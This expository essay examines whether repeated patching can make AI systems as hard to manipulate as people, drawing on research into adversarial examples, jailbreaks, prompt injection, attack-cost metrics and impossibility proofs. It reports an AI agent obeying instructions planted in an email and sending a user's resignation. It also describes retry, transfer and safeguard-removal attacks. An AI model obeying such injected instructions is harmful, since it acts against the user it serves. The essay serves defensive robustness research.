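# Can patching make AI systems no more vulnerable to manipulation than humans?

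## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as intended when somebody designs its inputs to make it fail. Current systems are only partly robust. Users have talked chatbots into answering requests that developers had trained them to refuse, and AI assistants have obeyed commands that outsiders hid in emails and web pages. Developers respond with patches, which are changes that stop people from exploiting a known weakness. They retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, or restrict what it can do. After a patch blocks one attack, somebody soon finds another.

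Manipulation here means getting a person or an AI system to act against their own rules, or against the interests of whoever they work for, through what they see, read or hear. No person is immune to it, so it would be odd to demand that AI systems be. It is more useful to ask whether patching can make them no easier to manipulate than a person would be in their place.

Suppose one could measure, year after year, how often a competent attacker succeeds against an AI system and against a person doing the same job. (Deciding how capable and careful that person should be is a problem in itself.) Repeated patching might bring the AI system's rate down to the human rate. Progress might instead stall partway, perhaps because each further gain would require giving up more usefulness than the developer will accept. Or the rate might never settle, falling after each patch and rising again as attackers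 find new weaknesses or a new model introduces its own. A good score in the week after a patch is compatible with any of these outcomes, so the evidence has to come from many rounds of attack and repair.

### Pictures, chatbots and agents

The oldest kind of attack in this literature is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the thing its name. They took pictures that an image classifier recognised correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that the eye can hardly find the difference. The classifier then labelled every one of the altered pictures they displayed an ostrich. Write x for the picture, as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier, and l for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack is a search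 for the smallest alteration r that does the job:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

On that scale of 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. In a test on handwritten digits, alterations computed to fool one network also fooled a second, differently built network on 20.3% of the images, while larger random noise fooled it on none. The weak spots are rare, but a search finds them easily, and different networks share some of them.

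A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is trained not to reveal the endings of novels. It refuses when a customer asks for an ending, but reveals it when the customer asks for a short school play in which two characters discuss the last chapter. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of forbidden requests, as this one would if it worked for every book in the shop.

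In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, so that it acts against its user. The danger is greatest with agents, AI systems that take actions with tools such as a browser, email or files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. One email in the inbox contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, though some writers call both prompt injection.

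### What the attacker has, and what the attack costs

Whether a system is "robust" depends on who is attacking it. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, counts the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim that the defence works may be impossible to disprove by experiment. The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a small change of input shifts the output, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with numerical scores.

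The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which an attack works, and the two can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63%. A developer who reports 1% and a red team (people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator) that reports 63% may therefore have tested the same system and found the same thing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or attacker goals.

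Attack cost is the time, computation or money needed to find an attack that works. Researchers and developers view it differently. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten adds no robustness. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of attacks that need a few days of computation on rented processors, and contrast them with breaking a cryptographic code, which would take more computation than anyone has. OpenAI, which has a product to defend, counts it as progress when attacks become harder and more expensive. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives that view some support, on the ground that limiting the attacker's effort makes a test more like a real attack.

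A comparison with people seems to need to account for how much effort an attacker must make. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes online scams whose operators slowly build a victim's trust over many conversations before asking for anything. An AI system that took as much work to deceive as a person does would arguably have reached the human level against such scammers, even if a laboratory with white-box access could still break it in an afternoon.

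### Four kinds of patch

Adversarial training, the patch closest to the model itself, retrains the model on attacks that somebody has found. For Atlas, its browser agent, OpenAI built an automated attacker from a language model. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of what the agent did, and the attacker revises the injection, repeating this several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the kinds of attack that succeed. By December 2025, it had shipped a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

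Filters are separate models that check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) cites figures from Anthropic, according to which the company's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. An early version also blocked many legitimate requests and raised computing costs by about 20%. Prompt injection is harder to filter when the planted text reads like ordinary office correspondence. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare catching such text to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

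The easiest patch is to add instructions. A developer can mark the trusted parts of a text and tell the model to focus on them, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. This takes minutes to write and requires no retraining, but it depends on the model following one set of instructions over another, which is what a prompt injection disrupts.

Lastly, a developer can limit what the system may do. Shadwell and Spânu use the example of a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The company expects customers to lie to this worker now and then, so a separate program caps the refund amount. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside address, a mechanism either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. This kind of patch makes a successful deception less damaging, so a system can become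 much safer while remaining as easy to fool as before.

All four assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, others can remove its safeguards. AI Frontiers reports that researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200.

### Why a blocked attack proves little

Suppose an office gets a lot of junk mail offering a free "holiday". The administrator saves a thousand of these messages and writes a filter that deletes any message containing that word. The attack success rate on the saved messages falls from 100% to zero. The sender notices that nobody replies any more and changes the spelling to "h0liday", with a zero, and every message gets through again. Testing the filter on ten thousand saved messages would not have helped, because they all had the original spelling.

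The saved messages are a static attack, meaning one that existed before the defence. The respelling is an adaptive attack, which someone designs or tunes to beat a particular defence. Failing a static test can show that a defence is bad, but passing shows only that one trick no longer works, and a real attacker would stop using it. Surveys have begun to state this limit as a rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, does not accept a test with a fixed attack and a fixed defence as evidence of robustness against anyone who knows the defence or can try repeatedly.

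Something very like the junk-mail story happens with real agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At worst, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks is not many, and the researchers had picked them because simple attacks already worked there, but the same pattern appeared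 in three of the four set-ups they tried. They think this happened because an attack tool keeps rewording a trick that works, so much of the larger collection was repetition.

The same team built a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts on a general set of tasks and the second is a share of tasks chosen for being vulnerable, but the first alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

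### From image classifiers to language models

The first patch dates from the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues mixed the examples back into the training data and found that this reduced a network's ordinary mistakes on handwritten digits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster way to generate adversarial examples. Researchers published defences for years afterwards, and others broke them, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* alone attacked seven defences in 2018.

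The field applied its existing methods to language models, where they worked less well. A short program beats any human attacker against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues recount that skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better against language models than programs do, because the programs are slow and expensive. Many researchers fell back on static tests that used fixed lists of old jailbreaks, although their field had spent a decade learning to distrust such tests. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, still regarded prompt injection as an open problem.

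### What people expect

Adam Gleave, chief executive of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, and his team kept beating a normally superhuman Go program even after several attempts to repair it. If researchers cannot solve the problem in so simple a domain, he told Scientific American for its July 2024 article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, there seems in the near term "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT". The inference has some force, because resisting an opponent is the whole point of a Go program and only one of a chatbot's aims, but it rests on a single game.

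In its 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy), a 45% chance that the solution comes afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never comes, in which case even superintelligent systems would stay exploitable. These are subjective guesses, and solving the problem here means only that nobody can in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet that standard and still be easier to manipulate than a human.

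The essay gives three reasons for pessimism. First, one of the best defences of 2022 could guarantee the right label for only 54.6% of a standard set of pictures under alterations the essay calls imperceptible, which is worse than a 2012 network had scored on unaltered pictures. Second, advances in machine learning help attackers as well as defenders, so the systems of 2040 may resist the attacks of 2020 but fall to those of 2039. Third, human-level intelligence does not confer immunity to manipulation, as the essay illustrates with cult members who gave up their possessions and sometimes their lives.

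Yet the same essay contains much of the case for hope. Greater capability often improves robustness, and some failures may come from incompetence that better systems won't have. Once much of the economy runs on AI, spending on defence could rival what the world spends on information security, and AI systems could do some of the research. Cryptography offers a precedent. For most of its history, codebreakers could keep up with codemakers, but a cipher adopted as a standard in 2001 has withstood public scrutiny ever since. The essay also allows that people may have adversarial examples too, which would make the human level of robustness lower than it looks. Nobody has found any because experiments on humans are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect.

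Shadwell and Spânu of OpenAI are more confident. They expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering (deception aimed at a person's trust or judgement) better than a human agent would, though they add that using such a model will not always be feasible or worth the cost. They report that as OpenAI's models became smarter, crude planted commands worked less well and attackers had to adopt the methods of con artists. The company's Atlas post adds that OpenAI can see inside its models, knows its own defences and has more computing power than most attackers, so it hopes to find weaknesses first and fix them faster. OpenAI sells these agents, which is a reason for some caution about its forecasts. But it also concedes that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This is consistent with its forecast, since an imperfect system can still resist manipulation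 better than people do.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because people can learn to spot a fraud, whereas the flaw in the agent is technical and only OpenAI can fix it. Schneier on Security calls current language models "far more gullible than people" and leaves open how much of this comes from the way they work and how much from the way developers train them. Developers can patch training choices, but they may not be able to patch a model that receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, or may need a new design to do so.

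Gleave and the two OpenAI authors could both be right, since he was talking about the next few years and they were talking about a limit. Their outlooks differ on whether resistance to manipulation grows along with general ability, and how fast. To measure this, FAR.AI's essay proposes plotting robustness and capability against the resources that go into a system and comparing the slopes. If robustness climbs more slowly than capability, the gap between them widens as systems improve. If it climbs at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and if it climbs faster, the gap closes. As of 2023, FAR.AI knew of no quantitative law describing how robustness grows with resources.

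## What "no more vulnerable than humans" means

Claiming that patching has brought an AI system to the human level requires a definition that an experiment could contradict. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Gleave and colleagues, 2024), a study of repaired Go programs, proposes one in an appendix. It calls a system human-robust in a given environment if even an all-knowing observer could not find a point where a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of the system's decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Roughly, the system at its worst has to do better than a person does on average.

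### The definition, clause by clause

Suppose an AI assistant pays a company's invoices. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier writes that its bank account has changed, and the assistant sends the money to the new account. The definition compares the assistant with ordinary accounts clerks handling that one message. The assistant isn't human-robust if clerks would nearly always have phoned the supplier first, but this failure doesn't count against it if most clerks would have paid too.

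"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it describes someone who has normal knowledge of a field but is not a genius. Tseng and colleagues also allow lay, expert, amateur, professional and world-champion versions of the standard. An assistant that falls only for frauds that would fool any clerk but not a fraud investigator meets the ordinary version and fails the expert one.

The observer decides when the human steps in. An amateur who played a whole game of Go in place of a superhuman program would usually play worse than the program, but he might easily avoid the one blunder that loses it the game. He couldn't pick out that moment himself without foreseeing the program's mistakes. He could find it in hindsight, but then he would also know how the trick turned out, which an ordinarily skilled player wouldn't know at the time. So the observer tells him only when to play.

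Even that is a hint, because a clerk called in to look at a single invoice out of ten thousand will guess that something is wrong with it. To find out what clerks ordinarily do, the researcher would have to slip the fraudulent invoice in among a day's honest ones.

The human has to do better "consistently" because anyone can make the right choice once by luck. Tseng and colleagues don't specify the probability this requires. If "consistently" means nine times in ten, a person who just meets the standard has about a 35% chance of getting ten such cases right in a row. Attacks can also be judged by whether they work once or consistently. Researchers often count a forbidden request as broken if at least one attempt works, whereas *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, counts it only if every attempt does. The stricter count suits an attacker who gets a single chance, such as someone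 who can plant only one email.

"Intentionally" rules out accidental good results. For example, some beginners at Go hurry to capture stones that their opponent couldn't have saved. This wastes moves, but it may also stop an adversary from using those stones in a later trick. When the beginners learn that the captures are unnecessary, they stop making them and lose the protection. Dropping this clause would count such accidents in the human's favour and make the standard harder for a machine to meet.

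The clause also matters for attacks that people wouldn't notice. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a shared document that looked like a company's policy on meetings but contained instructions to ChatGPT, in lettering that a human reader would be unlikely to see. A person summarising the document wouldn't have obeyed the instructions, but if she never saw them, she didn't intentionally resist them either. If she were given the plain text that the model received, she would probably see that the instructions were meant for software and ignore them on purpose, so the model would have failed where she succeeded. An experimenter has to decide whether putting a human in the system's place means giving her the system's input or letting her look at the page as people do.

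What counts as "substantially" better depends on the task. In Go, Tseng and colleagues use winning or losing as the measure, though they mention a stricter version that would also count a difference of, say, more than five points in the final score. The environment is the range of opponents or inputs that the claim covers. For the Go programs, it consists of opponents that somebody could train with a reasonable amount of computation while querying the program's network but not reading its internal parameters. No machine could pass without some limit of this kind, because one can always imagine an unbeatable opponent that resigns when it detects a human at the board, so that human help would always improve the result.

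A human-robust system can still fail where people in its place would fail too. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* (hiblick, 2026) lists tricks that work on both people and AI systems, including impersonation, gradually expanding the victim's trust, and appealing to pity. An AI system that fell only for these tricks, and only when people would, could be human-robust. The repaired Go programs did not meet even the weakest version of the standard, because an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

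The definition is also one-sided. *A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification* (2021) had earlier defined human-like robustness as the part of a machine's robustness that people share. Machines also have strengths that people lack, such as detecting a watermark in an image. Under the definition of Tseng and colleagues, these strengths don't count, so a program that detects every watermark but falls for one trick that an ordinary person would see through isn't human-robust.

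### Failure rates, attack costs and total losses

Most published results use simpler measures, most commonly the chance of failure per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. One could compare these rates with the share of people who fall for a trick the first time they encounter it, but they don't account for attackers who keep trying. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken many defences, explains in the podcast *The Adversarial Mind* that if a classifier catches 70% of attacks, he just tries four times and probably succeeds.

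Attack cost takes persistence into account. Tseng and colleagues define it for Go as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats the program in at least a share 1 − p of games, using no more computation per move than the program does. Researchers can only find an upper bound, since an attack nobody has tried may need less computation. For p = 50%, one upper bound is the computation needed to train the program itself, because an identical program would win half its games against it. An attacker who can copy the program needs no training, so the attack cost falls to zero. For a person, the nearest equivalent is the time and money a con artist spends, and money is perhaps the only unit that can measure both kinds of attack.

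Someone who runs an AI system, or insures it, will care more about the total expected loss over all its copies:

expected loss = number of attacks × chance that an attack works × average damage when it does

Suppose a million copies of an assistant each face one attack, which has a 0.1% chance of working and costs $100 when it does. The expected loss is $100,000, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, about 1,000 of them fail and the total loss is close to $100,000. If they all share the same weakness, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them fails and a 0.1% chance that they all do, costing $100 million. The operator therefore has to consider more than the expected loss.

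A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Tseng and colleagues also measure how fast a Go program's results against a given opponent improve when the program has more time to search for its moves. One opponent they trained won most of its games when the program searched moderately but hardly any when it searched eight times as much, so the program did well on this measure. It did badly on attack cost, because training the opponent took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program. It wasn't human-robust either, since it lost by filling in the last free point beside its own stones, which an amateur would have avoided by playing almost anywhere else.

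A high attack cost is also neither necessary nor sufficient for human-robustness. An AI clerk that falls for exactly the frauds that fool human clerks is human-robust, even if one of those frauds takes only a phone call. A classifier that fails only on pictures that cost a million dollars to find has a high attack cost, but if anybody can see what the pictures show, it isn't human-robust in an environment that includes attackers with a million dollars.

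### What an attacker can do to a model but not to a person

A person who has just refused a suspicious request remembers it, is warier the next time, and may warn her colleagues. With a chatbot, an attacker can open a new conversation, and unless the service keeps a memory of the last one, the model starts again exactly as it was. The attacker can change one word, see what difference it makes, and repeat this thousands of times. Nobody can run the same experiment on a person, because the first attempt affects how she responds to the next.

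The attacker may also be able to practise in private. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computer, where its developer can't see the failed attempts that might have given warning. They also have white-box access, meaning they can inspect the model's internals, so they can calculate what to change where a con artist has to guess. The nearest thing to a private copy of a person is a machine that perceives things in a similar way. The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, published by FAR.AI, describes subtle changes to images that researchers developed using a group of computer vision programs and then showed to people. The changes biased what people saw by 2% or 3%, so the method works but so far gives an attacker very little.

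Most importantly, an attack that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others, and it may work on different models as well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, after which the organisers replayed successful attacks against 19 models. One attack for each forbidden behaviour made the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of cases, and using ten raised the rate to nearly 100% on most models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. The rates would be lower for an attacker who couldn't reuse other people's successful attacks. Even so, a single template, with only the request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours on one of Google's models and 33% on one of Meta's.

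An attack that works on one model doesn't always work on another. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download, but on none of the closed models in their competition. In that competition, attackers could read the conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would often lack these advantages, so the researchers treat the competitors' success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single message. Con artists also reuse their scripts, but people vary, so a script that fools one clerk may fail on the next.

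People are easier targets in other ways. They get tired, so a fraudster may do better at the end of a long shift, and some take bribes. In OpenAI's comparison of an agent with a customer service worker, a customer threatens harm unless he gets a refund. The worker may fear for their own safety or their family's, but the model has no body or family to protect.

A criminal can't actually pay a model or hurt it, which removes the kinds of pressure that work even on people who know exactly what is going on. But models aren't immune to talk of money or danger. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in their essay on Schneier on Security that language models regularly give in to flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a child. They also describe something a little like fatigue, in which models go wrong when the material becomes too long and complicated.

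Developers also have an advantage over employers. When a company learns of a new fraud, it has to teach every employee about it, and some will forget. A developer can change every copy of a hosted model overnight. Because the copies are identical, an attacker can reuse an attack that works on one of them, but the developer can also protect them all with a single repair, if it holds.

### Three attempts against a thousand

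How much the retries matter is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that each attempt to deceive a certain person has a 5% chance of working, and that she stops listening after three. Assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The attacker fails only if all three attempts fail, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Each attempt on a model has only a 0.1% chance of working, but the attacker can make 1,000 fresh ones:

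1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The model is fifty times harder to deceive than the person on any single attempt, but the attacker is still more than four times as likely to eventually succeed against the model. To lower the attacker's overall chance against the model to 14%, the developer would need to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.015%, or one in 6,500. Stopping each attacker after about 150 attempts would have the same effect, provided the developer can recognise the same attacker under a new name.

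Assuming that attempts are independent probably exaggerates the danger to the person, who grows more suspicious after the first one. The assumption is more accurate for the model, because each conversation starts afresh. However, the 0.1% is an average, and some forbidden requests may be much easier to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 1% of the time and the other nine never do. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with about 10% of them rather than 63%. For a given average, such unevenness can only lower this share, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

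Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work out what happens when the success rates vary in this way. They assume that each request has its own fixed rate, and that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the attacker breaks is then approximately

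1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is 0.5, the attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still hold out. With a single rate for all requests, the holdouts would disappear much faster. A low α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, and these are the ones that take longest to break.

The researchers tested the formula with three attack tools on two language models and 159 forbidden requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would be broken after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which takes each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12 points on average and was never too high. It tends to be too low because it assumes that a request that wasn't broken in 100 attempts never will be.

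They also found that the ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against one of the models, a crude attack tool did worse than a sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the crude tool had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the sophisticated one. A comparison between people and AI systems could reverse in the same way, so a study that tests each with one attempt may be wrong about which is more vulnerable to an attacker who can make hundreds.

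Real attackers also learn from their failures, which could make their later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as they would if each attempt had the same chance of success. But the totals combine people of very different skill working on 41 scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether one attacker's hundredth attempt on a scenario is as likely to succeed as their first.

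### Which people, and whether their level is high enough

The human side of the comparison can also be defined in different ways. Schneier and Raghavan describe three things that protect a fast-food worker from being persuaded to hand over the money in the till: instincts about what is normal, habits of trust learned from other people, and the employer's training and procedures. The worker can also admit to being unsure and ask the boss. The same worker would lose most of these protections alone at a screen in a researcher's laboratory. A fair comparison would either test the worker with colleagues and procedures against the AI system with its filters and approval steps, or remove these supports from both.

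Even with the supports, people sometimes do badly. Schneier on Security describes a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and over a long call persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Those managers presumably had more training than their staff. If the human standard includes such cases, it is lower than most people would guess if they imagined themselves taking the call.

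OpenAI has compared AI agents to two quite different kinds of people. According to The Decoder, the company wants users to be able to trust an agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Its other comparison is to a customer service worker whose employer expects customers to mislead them. A system could be much harder to manipulate than the worker and still much easier to manipulate than the colleague, so anyone claiming that a system has reached the human level needs to specify which of the two they mean.

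Attackers can also choose their victims, which an average doesn't reflect. If the person whom each attempt fools 5% of the time is one of 100 employees with the same odds, the attacker can send one message to each employee instead of trying her three times. There is then a 99.4% chance that at least one employee will be fooled, if they decide independently. When a single click is enough to harm the company, the human level is that of whoever is least careful that day, so an AI system that handled all the messages would have a much easier standard to beat.

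Being no more vulnerable than humans may still be too low a standard for a system that millions of people use, depending on what changes when AI takes over work from people. If the amount of work and the attackers' behavior stay the same, equal robustness means equal losses, however many copies do the work. But the amount of work may grow. A firm that paid a clerk to read 1,000 emails a day might have an agent read a million, and the failure rate would then have to fall a thousandfold to keep losses the same. More people may also attempt attacks, because a trick that works on every copy is worth far more effort than one that works on a single clerk.

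The extra emails presumably benefit the firm, though, and it may be willing to accept losses that grow in step with the benefits. People make the same trade-off when they use payment cards despite card fraud. The trade-off is harder to defend when every copy of the system can fail on the same day, because insurers and customers can absorb small, steady losses much more easily than the same amount all at once. It is harder still when nobody can reverse the damage. A system that drafts replies for a shop might reasonably be only as hard to fool as an ordinary clerk, while one that moves money for a whole banking system should probably be much harder to fool than the people it replaces.

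## Mathematical results on whether weaknesses can be eliminated

Several researchers have set out to prove that AI systems will always have weaknesses, however often developers patch them. A valid proof would rule out perfect robustness. It would bear on whether AI systems can match people only if it relied on a property that people don't share, so it matters whether each proof also applies to the human brain.

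A proof that a weakness exists doesn't necessarily show that anyone can find it, or that an attacker could find it with a practical amount of effort. For example, a file encrypted with a 128-bit key certainly has a weakness, because the right key opens it and trying every possible key would eventually find the right one. But a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

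The number of possible prompts is similarly finite if a system limits their length. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. If one of them defeats a model, an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. Any weakness in a system with a length limit can therefore be found in principle, and the practical question is how long the search would take.

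### Guardrails, Gödel and undecidable rules

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. Guardrails here include all rules, filters and other controls around a model. The paper appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented it as a mathematical proof that no AI system can be completely secure.

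The argument builds on Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of a certain kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has unprovable truths of its own. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) had already compared each round of retraining in adversarial training to adding an axiom.

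The preprint version of the proof (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since one can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. A checker accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it. For any number n, the statement "no program of length n or less prints the prompt x" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each prints at most one prompt.

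Suppose the checker could verify, for one of the blocked prompts, that no program shorter than n can print it. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then prints the prompt that the proof is about. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that no program this short can print the prompt. So the checker can never verify any of these statements, even though they are true.

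This is a known form of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, and the reasoning is sound for ideal systems. But the unverifiable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. For example, a policy could forbid every prompt containing the word "casserole". This blocks infinitely many prompts, and one line of code enforces it without error. A checker can't verify that printing a long prompt about casseroles requires a long program, but the filter still blocks the prompt. Vassilev's theorem holds in this case and no forbidden prompt gets through, so his conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The search program in the proof also has to list the blocked prompts, which it can do only if something can already identify them.

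Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. One branch of that proof covers the case in which every blocked prompt has a short program. The statement is then false, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. In any case, when the length is limited, a complete list of forbidden prompts would be a perfect guardrail, though far too long to write.

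The analogy is also imperfect because a set of axioms can leave a statement undecided, while a guardrail has to either allow or block every prompt. Its developer can make it block any prompt it can't determine to be safe. Uncertainty then makes the system less useful but no less safe.

Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of real guardrails. He describes many ways to disguise a forbidden request, and human language is ambiguous enough to allow more. This is a reasonable argument from experience, but it isn't a mathematical proof.

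*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a guard that reads a model's output and must block every text that a rule forbids while passing every other text. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether a text breaks it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could check any text by searching for a prompt that leads the model to produce it and seeing whether the guard blocks it. This procedure would itself be an algorithm for deciding the rule, so an undecidable rule can't have a perfect guard.

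Rules about wording, like the one about casseroles, are decidable, but rules about what a program will do often aren't. Suppose a company forbids programs that would ever delete its customers' records. Take any program that deletes nothing and add a final instruction to delete the records. The new program breaks the rule if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program finishes, so no guard can enforce the company's rule perfectly by reading programs.

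The same researchers prove that under an undecidable rule, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a developer could attach a list of corrections and obtain a perfect guard, which is impossible. Correcting mistakes one at a time therefore never eliminates them all. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly shows that no finite blacklist can include every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

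A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely. Suppose a finite collection of texts accounts for 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, though no single algorithm can construct them all. Their impossibility result also doesn't apply if the model's outputs have a maximum length.

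A human reviewer who had to read programs and predict whether they would ever delete the records would face the same limit, unless people can decide things that no algorithm can. The theorem therefore rules out perfection for both humans and AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems can match humans. It also has little bearing on the kind of manipulation con artists use. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead their recipient to cause harm, but only for a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that this is "not a theorem about persuasion".

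One result in the Gödel tradition does separate people from machines. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), if a system is accurate and people trust it, there are problems that people can solve and the system can't. These problems involve the system's own behaviour, and retraining it to solve one produces a new system with a new problem it can't solve. But this is a limit on reasoning, which is very different from a vulnerability to manipulation, such as being tricked into sending money to a fraudster.

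### Why most pictures may lie near a boundary

Another group of proofs uses geometry. A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. If a picture lies close to the edge of its region, a small change can give it a different label. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows that under certain conditions nearly every picture lies close to an edge.

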